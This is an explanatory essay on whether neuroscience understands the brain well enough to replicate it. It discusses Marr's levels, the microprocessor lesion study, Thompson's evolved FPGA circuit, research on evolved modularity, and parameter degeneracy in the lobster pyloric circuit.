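# Whether the brain is understood well enough to replicate, and why evolved neural systems are hard to reverse engineer

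## What it would mean to understand or replicate a brain

Brain cells exchange electrical and chemical signals that produce perception, memory and movement. Neuroscientists have recorded from single nerve fibres for about a century. They know a great deal about individual cells but much less about how large numbers of them together produce a behaviour. NIH (2025), the US government's medical research agency, considers a deep, mechanistic understanding of the human brain one of the greatest challenges of the present generation.

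Understanding a brain well enough to replicate it is a kind of reverse engineering, which means working out from a finished system what its parts do and how they produce its behaviour. An engineer who takes a radio apart can assume that somebody designed it and gave each part a job, but brains evolved without a plan. Whether neuroscientists know enough to replicate a brain depends on how well they can reverse engineer a system that nobody designed, and on what "replicate" means, since the word covers several different projects.

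### Neurons and their signals

Neurons are the nervous system's signalling cells. According to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 of them, an adult fruit fly 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion.

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Ion channels, which are proteins that form pores in the membrane, let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through, and many of them open or close as the voltage changes. If a neuron's inputs push the voltage past a threshold, sodium channels open, the inflow raises the voltage further, and still more channels open. Within a millisecond or so the voltage shoots up and falls back. This pulse is a spike, and it travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon. (Some neurons, including many in worms and in insects' eyes, never spike and pass on smoothly varying voltages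 instead.)

The conductance of a type of channel is how readily current passes through it. A neuron's mix of channels largely determines its intrinsic properties, the electrical characteristics it has apart from its connections. The same input can make one cell fire once and another fire steadily, and some cells fire in rhythmic bursts with no input.

Axons end at synapses, junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres. An arriving spike makes the sending cell release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and moves its voltage towards the threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). Some neurons also have gap junctions, through which current flows directly between cells. Many synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and much of learning depends on these changes.

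Other chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, work more slowly and more widely. These neuromodulators change how neurons or synapses respond, often across a whole circuit, so the same wiring can give different outputs at different times. Many neuromodulators diffuse between cells outside synapses, which neuroscientists call extrasynaptic signalling.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images show the shapes of cells but contain very little information about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels a cell has, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State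 of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. These receptors and channels help determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the cell fires. Neurons also signal to each other outside synapses, without a physical connection that could be traced in the images.

### Recording and perturbing neurons

To see what neurons do, researchers have to record from living ones. With a patch clamp, an experimenter seals a glass pipette onto the membrane of a single cell and measures its currents more than 10,000 times a second, usually for minutes or hours before the cell deteriorates. Electrode arrays pick up spikes from hundreds or thousands of cells with millisecond precision, but only from cells near the electrodes.

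Calcium imaging can record many neurons at once, but only slowly. Researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein that lights up when it binds calcium, which rushes into a neuron when it fires, and they film the glow through a microscope. They have recorded about a million neurons in the mouse cortex this way, but at only about one frame a second. The glow also fades slowly. One common version of the protein takes about 150 milliseconds to fade by half, and in that time a neuron firing fifty times a second fires seven more spikes. Newer versions take about 40 milliseconds to fade by half. Proteins that respond directly to voltage can show single spikes, but their signal is faint, and the strong light they need usually damages the tissue within minutes. Brain scanners are of little use here. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen over seconds, and each cubic millimetre of the image averages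 the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*, both at speeds well below neurons' maximum firing rate. Chemical signals are even harder to record, and working sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators.

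Even a perfect recording of neural activity would not establish which neurons cause others to fire. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A may drive B, or another cell may drive both. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by perturbation, which means activating, silencing or altering a part to learn what it causes. In this case, they would make A fire, or keep it quiet, and watch B. The usual tool is optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel or pump and then switch those neurons on or off with light. Light from an ordinary optical fibre scatters and reaches many cells, but holographic methods can target single ones. Modellers also need such experiments, because many different settings of a model's parameters fit the same recorded activity, even where the connectome is known.

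### Marr's three levels

The British vision scientist David Marr gave the best-known argument that someone could know a brain's wiring, every spike, and the effect of silencing each cell, and still not understand that brain. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that a machine that processes information must be explained at three levels. A pocket calculator illustrates these levels.

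The computational level describes what the calculator does and why. It adds, and addition has the same properties on any machine, so the order of the numbers makes no difference and adding zero changes nothing. Marr, whose own example was a shop's cash register, explained why it adds using four rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow. These rules define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying in two lots should cost the same as paying in one, and returning an item should cancel its price.

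An algorithm-level account describes how a system represents information and what steps it takes to compute, apart from the material that carries them out. The calculator might hold decimal digits, add them from the right and carry, or it might convert everything to binary first. Marr noted that pocket calculators mostly worked in decimal and general-purpose computers in binary. Their answers to most sums look the same, but 0.1 has no exact form in the usual binary format, so a computer that adds it ten times gets slightly less than 1, while a decimal machine gets exactly 1. Psychologists use such differences to study people, since different algorithms break down in different ways under strain.

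The level of implementation concerns the physical material that performs the computation. Transistors can add numbers by carrying digits, and so can a child with a pencil. The three levels are ways of analysing one machine, and Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that they are not ordered from small things to large ones.

Marr had come to this view because his own work disappointed him. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, stores motor skills, with 15 million cells of one type that can each learn more than 200 patterns. Even if the theory was right, he wrote, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. Other researchers had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but that did not let anyone program a hand detector either. Marr thought that studying perception through neurons alone was like studying bird flight through feathers alone,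 without aerodynamics.

The calculator is an easy example, though, because its designers decided what it was for. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), a collection of answers from twelve neuroscientists, Ehud Ahissar objects that nobody gave brains tasks. They evolved while managing to survive, and he thinks treating them as machines for solving known tasks misleads more than it helps. That seems too strong as an argument against the computational level, since researchers can ask what an eye's signals are useful for without assuming that anyone chose their purpose. But his objection does mean that researchers have to guess the task as well as the method, and they can guess wrong.

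### Prediction, emulation and building on the same principles

The levels help to separate three projects that talk of replicating a brain tends to run together.

One project is to predict a system's behaviour, which requires many examples of its inputs and outputs but no knowledge of its internal workings. Zanichelli and colleagues call the result a simulation. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, it matches the system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. The researchers imagine a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Any simulation could similarly be wrong about cases its examples don't cover.

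An emulation also matches the outputs, and does so by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The distinction goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Someone could copy a calculator gate by gate into software, and the copy would add correctly even if that person didn't know what carrying was. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) likewise describes brain emulation as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The copier needs the connectome, the strength of the synapses, the way each type of cell responds to its inputs and, if the copy is to learn, the rules by which synapses change, but not an algorithm-level account of the brain.

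Copying a brain still requires some theory, because the copier has to choose the level of detail. Someone copying a calculator can ignore the colour of the wires, and we know this because we understand how digital circuits work. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of brains. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, neuromodulators, particular proteins and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the details a faithful copy may need.

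They also set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues give its conditions. The model must

- cover approximately all of the neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- include a diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which ignore a cell's shape; and
- run at the timescale of spikes.

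The most common point neuron model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. The conditions for counting as an emulation include neither neuromodulation nor learning, so the standard is fairly minimal. Meeting it shows only that a model is the right kind of thing to be an emulation. Faithfulness, meaning how well the model's predictions match the living brain, is measured separately. Attempts to emulate mouse and human brains are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

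The remaining project is to build a machine that works on the same principles as the brain. Aircraft designers needed to understand aerodynamics but did not need to copy feathers. Similarly, someone who knew what the brain computes when it recognises faces, and the algorithm it uses, could program a computer to do the same without a connectome. It is hard, however, to know that the principles are the same. In 1976 Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images to recover depth. Evidence from human perception later convinced them that the brain does not use this algorithm, so they replaced it but kept their theory of what the brain computes.

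Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed adding learning and evolution above Marr's levels. One reason was that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can train a machine to do it without finding out which algorithm the machine ends up with. To learn that algorithm, the builder would have to reverse engineer the machine as well as the original system.

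Whether a copy of any of these kinds would be conscious is a separate question.

### What neuroscientists mean by understanding

Neuroscientists disagree about which of these achievements would count as understanding the brain. *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022) collects nine answers. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon proposed a "litmus test" of whether we can build one. Michele Basso of UCLA wanted to be able to take a thing apart, or break it, and get it working again. Zahid Padamsey of the University of Edinburgh imagined a supercomputer that simulated every atom of a brain. He said it would predict what the brain does but we would understand nothing, because the model would have far too many parameters. In his view, we understand more as we reduce the number of parameters without losing much predictive power.

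Supporters of the building test often quote the physicist Richard Feynman's line, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Ahissar quotes it, and so does Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which argues that we will come to understand brains by building them in software. Taken strictly, the line makes creating a thing necessary for understanding it but not sufficient, and Padamsey rejects the claim that it is sufficient. Paton is closer to Padamsey than the quotation suggests, because his test requires building on the same principles rather than making an exact replica, and he expects that a builder could leave out much of the biology. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's collection, the AI researcher Dileep George asks for more. He wants a system with human flexibility and common sense, and then a detailed mapping from that system to the brain's small circuits.

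Others doubt that the old sense of "understanding" will survive. Jeff Lichtman, who maps connectomes at Harvard, told Nautilus that it has to evolve, and asked whether anybody understands New York City. Peter Dayan, of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, would accept a coarse and partly wrong model if it predicted well enough to guide treatment, though he acknowledges that it would not satisfy a colleague with different questions. The Transmitter reports that neuroscientists are split over whether foundation models, large networks that can predict the brain's responses, will help explain how brains work.

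Arjun Bharioke, of the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology in Basel, offers a more modest standard in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre collection. He would like to look at a group of neurons, with their connections and activity, and correctly predict what a particular neuron will do next. A replica would not satisfy him. He says the field currently lacks even general rules for making such predictions.

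## Two chips, one designed and one evolved

Neuroscientists can't check their explanations of a brain against a known correct one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the computer scientist Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording therefore tested the field's methods on a machine that engineers already understand completely. The machine was the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975 that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. They had a complete wiring diagram, a recording of every part at every moment and the ability to break any part. No brain researcher has any of these for a large brain, yet Jonas and Kording learned very little about how the chip works.

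### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

An electrical engineering student can explain the 6502 at several levels. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The circuit that adds is built from one-bit adders, each adder from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors that act as switches. A successful method would lead an investigator towards some part of this description.

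The wiring diagram came from the Visual6502 project, whose members stripped the casing from several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. They then wrote a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial games. The simulator is an emulation in the sense used here, because its builders needed to know how a transistor responds to its inputs but not that the chip contains an adder. One simple rule covers every transistor on the chip, whereas neurons follow many different rules that their wiring doesn't reveal.

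Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal. Each run covered ten seconds of a game starting up, with nobody playing.

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes to sort the transistors around three of the registers into groups with similar connections. One group held stored values in time with the chip's clock, two groups mostly inverted signals, and another controlled when the registers could use a shared set of wires. These regularities were real, but the 6502 has only one physical type of transistor, so the "cell types" were positions in the circuit and did not reveal how the processor works.

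Next came the lesions. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" state, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

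A game is a list of instructions stored in memory, and the processor's transistors do small general jobs, such as adding one bit to another. None of the 186 transistors is therefore specialised for Donkey Kong, though someone who found a neuron whose loss abolished one behaviour and spared two others might conclude that the neuron was specialised for that behaviour. Suppose that Donkey Kong needs one of these jobs before its first frame and the other two games don't. Removing a transistor involved in that job would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed the same job. The apparent specialisation comes from the experimenters' choice of games. Researchers who delete single units from artificial networks risk making the same mistake.

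The recordings were also misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because the transistors were more active at some stages of the game than at others.

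Most pairs among 64 transistors were barely correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in groups of neurons and have often hoped that it would reveal how the neurons interact, but on the chip it did not reveal how the transistors interact. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like those in brain recordings, with different frequencies in different places, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

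They also tried Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict another signal's future. The test correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip stores the results of its calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Dimensionality reduction, which approximates the activity of thousands of units with a few underlying signals, did best. Jonas and Kording used it to approximate the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six signals, which they compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the opposite phases of the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. An investigator who knew nothing about the 6502 would have learned from these that it has a clock and uses a memory, but little about what it does with the memory's contents.

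### Objections to the microprocessor study

The study divided neuroscientists. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas recalled that some people at a workshop said they had the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains respond variably, while chips respond the same way each time, and that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. A chip can also run any program without changing its hardware, whereas a brain has no separate software, and learning alters its connections.

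Jonas and Kording accept that the 6502 chip and the brain differ in many ways, but they think many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It is small, it does the same thing every time, and it has one kind of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. Spare circuits in the brain would make lesions harder to interpret. They see little reason to trust a method on a brain if it fails on the 6502.

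That reply seems right about the recordings but weaker about the lesions. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their stored programs, which are outside the processor, so no search among the processor's transistors could have found the difference. In a brain, skills differ largely in the neurons and synapses themselves. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that large mammalian brains have far more specialised parts than the chip does, and neurologists have long known that damage to particular regions removes particular abilities. A lesion can therefore show which region an ability depends on. It still doesn't show how that region works, and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that this is the core problem his field is struggling with.

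A better experiment would have been to run a program that only adds and look for the transistors it needs. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* sketches a similar approach, describing the chip's modules one at a time and then using the connectome to fit them together. Jonas and Kording agree that controlling the code would have made the lesions far more meaningful. They used whole games because neuroscientists have no equivalent control over an animal. Even a simple laboratory task can involve attention, several senses and movement at once.

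Jonas and Kording add that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. This is a strong argument for Marr's computational level, since an investigator with some idea of what a system computes knows what to look for in the data. Jonas and Kording claimed only that neuroscientists would not understand a processor with their current approaches, not that they could never understand one. The study is good evidence for that narrower claim, and against the hope that complete data and standard analyses will be enough.

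### A circuit produced by selection

Sejnowski also noted that a small team designed the 6502, while evolution produced the brain. This probably makes the brain harder to understand. Anyone who searches the 6502 for an adder will eventually find one, because engineers put it there. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit he had produced by simulated evolution. No engineer had laid it out, so he had to work out which parts mattered.

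Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can reconfigure by writing bits to the chip's memory. He used a ten-by-ten corner of the array, where a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish waves that last about 100,000 times longer than that, which many people thought would be impossible.

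A desktop computer ran the selection. It generated fifty random strings and loaded them one by one onto the real chip. For each string, it played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored the string by how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the best string expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle one. It often spliced two parents together and gave each offspring an average of 2.7 random mutations. Each test took five seconds, and the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

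At first, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best circuit essentially copied its input to its output. By generation 1,100, it held the output almost perfectly steady for the low tone. By generation 1,400, the output had lost that steadiness, but it was mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high one, with very odd waveforms. From generation 3,500, the circuit did what Thompson wanted, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100.

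Thompson then looked for the parts the circuit needed. About half of the cells and wires had no connected path to the output. He held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. He could not fix the last 32 cells without harming performance, even though some of them had no connected path to the output. One of them computed a value that no other cell received, yet holding that value constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

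Even a complete and correct wiring diagram of the evolved chip left out interactions that the circuit needed. A connectome likewise leaves out extrasynaptic signalling.

Engineers later traced the influence of the unconnected cells to small delays in signals that pass through or beside them, but the timing mechanism remained unexplained. The circuit showed no detectable activity during an input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end it responded according to how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a version built from separate chips reproduced this behavior. Both copied the circuit's logic but missed some physical property of the original chip. A brain emulation could fail in the same way if its level of detail leaves out a physical property that the brain relies on.

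The circuit also depended partly on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. But when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the two tones began to flicker.

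The circuit's performance also got worse on another chip of the same model. Chips that share a design differ slightly in their physical properties. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded identical settings for a simple hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of one model, and it ran at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz. The basic result does not depend on Thompson's discontinued chip, since *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a tone discriminator that evolved on current hardware. Thompson thought that evolution could produce sturdier circuits if each candidate had to work on about ten chips at different temperatures. His own circuit had not evolved under that requirement, so nothing had removed its dependence on one chip.

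### What selection does without a designer

Thompson explained why engineers don't build circuits like this. Designing one on paper would require equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts may interact, and repeating the process at each higher level. Those restrictions are meant to make design manageable, but they also help with reverse engineering. For example, someone can study a radio's amplifier without worrying that it depends on the tuner's casing.

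Selection has no such restrictions because it acts on the behaviour of the whole system. A change survives if the system performs at least as well with it, even if no one can explain why. Thompson's logic cells are small groups of transistors that amplify voltages, and they behave like true-or-false gates only under certain design rules. Selection did not enforce those rules, so the circuit used the transistors' continuous voltages and the leakage between neighbouring cells, both of which an engineer would have treated as faults.

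Selection also has to start from what already exists. Each generation consists of altered copies of the last, and a change that would help only after ten further changes has little chance of surviving. Thompson ran into this problem when he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Those earlier attempts failed, and he concluded that the score had to reflect very small improvements. Evolution in animals also builds on old parts. For example, two of the tiny bones that carry sound through the mammalian middle ear descend from bones of the reptilian jaw joint. Studying only what such a part does now will not explain why it has its shape, and a part with a long history may do several jobs.

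Nothing in this process favours a system that people can understand. Thompson's scoring rule measured voltages, so a tangled circuit scored as well as a clear one that produced the same voltages. Between generations 1,100 and 1,400, the evolving circuit's neat output gave way to strange waveforms as it became better at its task and harder to understand.

### When evolution produces modules

Living things are in many respects less tangled than Thompson's circuit, so that explanation is incomplete. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, lists some of the evidence. Parts of proteins keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and altering specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. A network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. Modules would help a reverse engineer a great deal if each had a recognisable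 function.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when successive goals combine the same subtasks in different ways. They tested this in simulations, including one in which networks viewed an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. The goal switched between reporting whether certain patterns appeared on both sides and reporting whether one appeared on either side. Both tasks use recognition of the left and right patterns, and only the final step differs. When goals switched in this way, the networks evolved a module for each subtask and adapted quickly to each change. With a fixed goal, they usually became non-modular, and even networks that started out modular soon lost their modules as they gained connections that improved their scores.

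Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, looked for the effect in nature and found that bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. This correlation supports the idea, but it is unclear how much the idea explains, because nobody knows how many natural environments change by recombining the same subtasks, or whether they do so often enough to produce modularity. The effect also depends on the model. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks faced alternating targets as hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and modularity did not increase at any of the settings tried.

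Pressure to reduce wiring can explain modules even when the goal never changes. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Several studies suggest that nervous systems keep their total wiring short. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether this pressure alone could create modules. They evolved populations of 1,000 small networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations, and the goal was always to detect whether patterns appeared on both sides. In 50 trials, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible inputs that a network classified correctly. In another 50, it also favoured networks with less wiring, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

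The modularity score, Q, compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. Q was typically 0.42 in networks evolved with a wiring penalty and 0.18 in those evolved without one. The inputs from the two sides of the retina fell into separate modules in 56% of the trials with the penalty and in none of the trials without it. The networks evolved with the penalty even performed slightly better, with a median of 100% correct answers against 98%.

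Networks that had evolved with a wiring cost also adapted faster. When Clune and colleagues changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", these networks typically needed 3 generations to master the new task, and the others needed 65. When the question changed from "either side" to "both sides", the figures were 12 and 222.5. The modules had arisen as a by-product of saving wire, but once they existed they made further evolution easier. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reported later simulations in which a cost on connections also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which did not happen without the cost.

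Thompson's circuit evolved to do a fixed task, with no penalty for extra connections. Both conditions were close to the worst case for producing separable parts. Brains should be less tangled, because animals face changing problems and longer axons carry a penalty. This limits the claim that evolved systems resist reverse engineering. Evolution can produce separable parts, and Clune and colleagues point out that modular networks are easier to understand. But such parts evolve only where they save wiring or help the organism adapt, and they may not match the divisions an investigator would draw.

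In the wiring-cost experiment, the modules that evolved did not always match subtasks. The retina task splits cleanly into a left half and a right half, yet 44% of the networks that evolved with a wiring cost did not keep the two sides' inputs in separate modules. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that doesn't split, in which a network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The wiring cost made those networks more modular too, although less so than on the retina task. An investigator who mapped their connections would find clusters and might reasonably look for the subtask each one performs, even though the task has none. Brain maps also show clusters, and according to Stanford, nobody yet knows what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy like the processor's.

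## The crab's stomach ganglion

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the foregut muscles of crabs and lobsters. It is one of the biological circuits closest to the 6502 in how well researchers know its wiring. Researchers can remove it and keep it alive in chilled salt water, where it keeps producing its rhythms. They can identify the same neurons in every animal, record from several at once, and silence or kill any of them. Fourteen of the neurons form the pyloric circuit, which pumps and filters food at the back of the stomach. Harris-Warrick, in *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* (1989), wrote that neurobiologists knew all of the circuit's synaptic connections but were still working out how it produced its rhythm.

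The rhythm has three phases and repeats about once a second. First, a neuron called AB and two called PD, all connected by gap junctions, fire a burst of spikes. This pacemaker group inhibits the circuit's other neurons, including one called LP and several called PY. Many neurons become more excitable just after inhibition ends, and LP is the first to rebound with a burst. The PY neurons fire next and end LP's burst by inhibiting it. Then the pacemakers fire again. LP rebounds before PY partly because the pacemakers inhibit LP mainly through a fast synapse and PY mainly through a slow one.

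The wiring diagram was not enough to explain this sequence. Early models that connected simple threshold units according to the diagram did not account for the rhythm. According to Harris-Warrick, modellers also needed to know how each neuron responds to its inputs, because the neurons respond very differently to the same input.

### The conductance equation

Models of this circuit therefore include each neuron's ion channels. The standard equation, which descends from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on squid axons, gives the rate at which a neuron's voltage changes:

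C × dV/dt = I(input) − (I₁ + I₂ + … + I₈)

V is the voltage across the membrane and dV/dt is its rate of change. C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to shift the voltage by a given amount. I(input) is any current that an experimenter injects. The other terms are the currents through the cell's eight types of channel, and each has the form

I = g × m^p × h^q × (V − E)

Here g is the maximal conductance, which the cell would have if every channel of that type were open. It depends mainly on how many of those channels the cell has. The variables m and h run from 0 to 1 and describe gates that open and close the channels. The exponents p and q are the numbers of each kind of gate. If p is 3, q is 0 and m is 0.5, an eighth of the maximal conductance is available.

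E is the voltage at which current through the channel stops. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) uses a model in which E is 50 millivolts for sodium and −80 for potassium. In a cell at −50 millivolts, V − E is −100 for sodium and +30 for potassium. The equation subtracts these currents, so open sodium channels raise the voltage and open potassium channels lower it.

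The gates respond to voltage, each at its own speed. During a spike, the sodium channels' m gates open first, and then their h gates close while potassium channels open. A computer calculates a spike by repeatedly updating V, m and h in tiny time steps. Synapses add similar currents, but their gates depend on the voltage of the sending cell.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has long studied how precisely an animal has to set these conductances. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder investigated this by brute force, using a pyloric circuit reduced to three model cells, one each for the pacemaker group, LP and PY, with seven inhibitory synapses between them. From a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they chose five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs that behaved like the real cells do in isolation. Among the five pacemakers,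 the sodium conductance varied up to fourfold and one of the potassium conductances up to fivefold, yet all five burst every 1.46 to 1.64 seconds in isolation.

Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. A strength of 0 removed the synapse, and 100 held the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed during the input. The 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapses made 20,250,000 circuits. Prinz and her colleagues simulated every one, which took several months.

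About 4 million circuits, or 20%, produced the three bursts in the right order with roughly the right overlap. Prinz and her colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. To pass, a circuit had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 measures, including cycle length and the fraction of the cycle each cell spends firing. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

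The successful circuits had very different parameters. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even when Prinz and her colleagues selected only the 633 circuits that came within 10% of one particular circuit on all 15 measures, most synapses still varied over the whole range.

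Biologists use the term degeneracy when different sets of parts or parameter values produce nearly the same behaviour, as they do here. The conductance equation helps to explain it. A neuron's voltage depends on the sum of its currents, and several types of channel act at similar voltages and speeds. A cell with less of one potassium current and more of another can therefore behave almost identically. Because selection acts on behaviour, it exerts little pressure towards either combination.

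Degeneracy is a serious problem for anyone who wants to work backwards from behaviour to parameters. In a regular rhythm, all 15 measures can be calculated from just six numbers: the length of the cycle, the lengths of the three bursts, and the delays before LP and PY start. The model has 31 conductances, eight in each cell and seven at synapses. Six numbers can rule out many settings of 31 unknowns but cannot generally determine them. A modeller who found one circuit with the correct rhythm would have no way to tell from the rhythm whether it was the lobster's circuit or one of the other 452,515. (Artificial networks pose a similar problem, since several algorithms can fit one network's behaviour.)

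Better search methods can describe this uncertainty but don't remove it. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020), Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues used simulations to train an artificial network that takes a recording and returns the whole range of parameters that could have produced it. They applied the method to a measured pyloric rhythm and again found many compatible circuits. In single-neuron models, though, measuring more features of the activity narrowed the range.

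### How much real animals vary

Prinz and her colleagues had found model circuits that could produce the rhythm, but had not established how many of them occur in lobsters. In *Models wagging the dog* (2007), Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that real circuits are built with such different parameters, and questioned whether a database of models could settle the matter.

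In *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network* (2006), Szűcs and Selverston reasoned that if each lobster balanced its currents in its own way, removing one current would upset the balance differently in each animal. They used a drug to block a potassium current called the A-current, and the rhythm sped up by similar amounts in all the preparations (mean 53%, standard deviation 11 percentage points). Drugs that blocked particular types of synapse also had consistent effects, and none of the treatments significantly increased the differences between animals. They concluded that lobsters probably tune their conductances tightly.

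This is good evidence against the idea that lobsters are scattered freely across the 452,516 solutions. It is weaker evidence that they are all nearly alike, because each test had between 6 and 21 recordings, too few to reliably detect a moderate increase in variation. *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?* (Vargas and Prinz, 2007) repeated the A-current experiment on all 452,516 models and separately simulated the effects of dopamine. Only some of the models responded as real circuits do, so the objection did rule out many solutions. But the models that passed still differed widely in some of their conductances.

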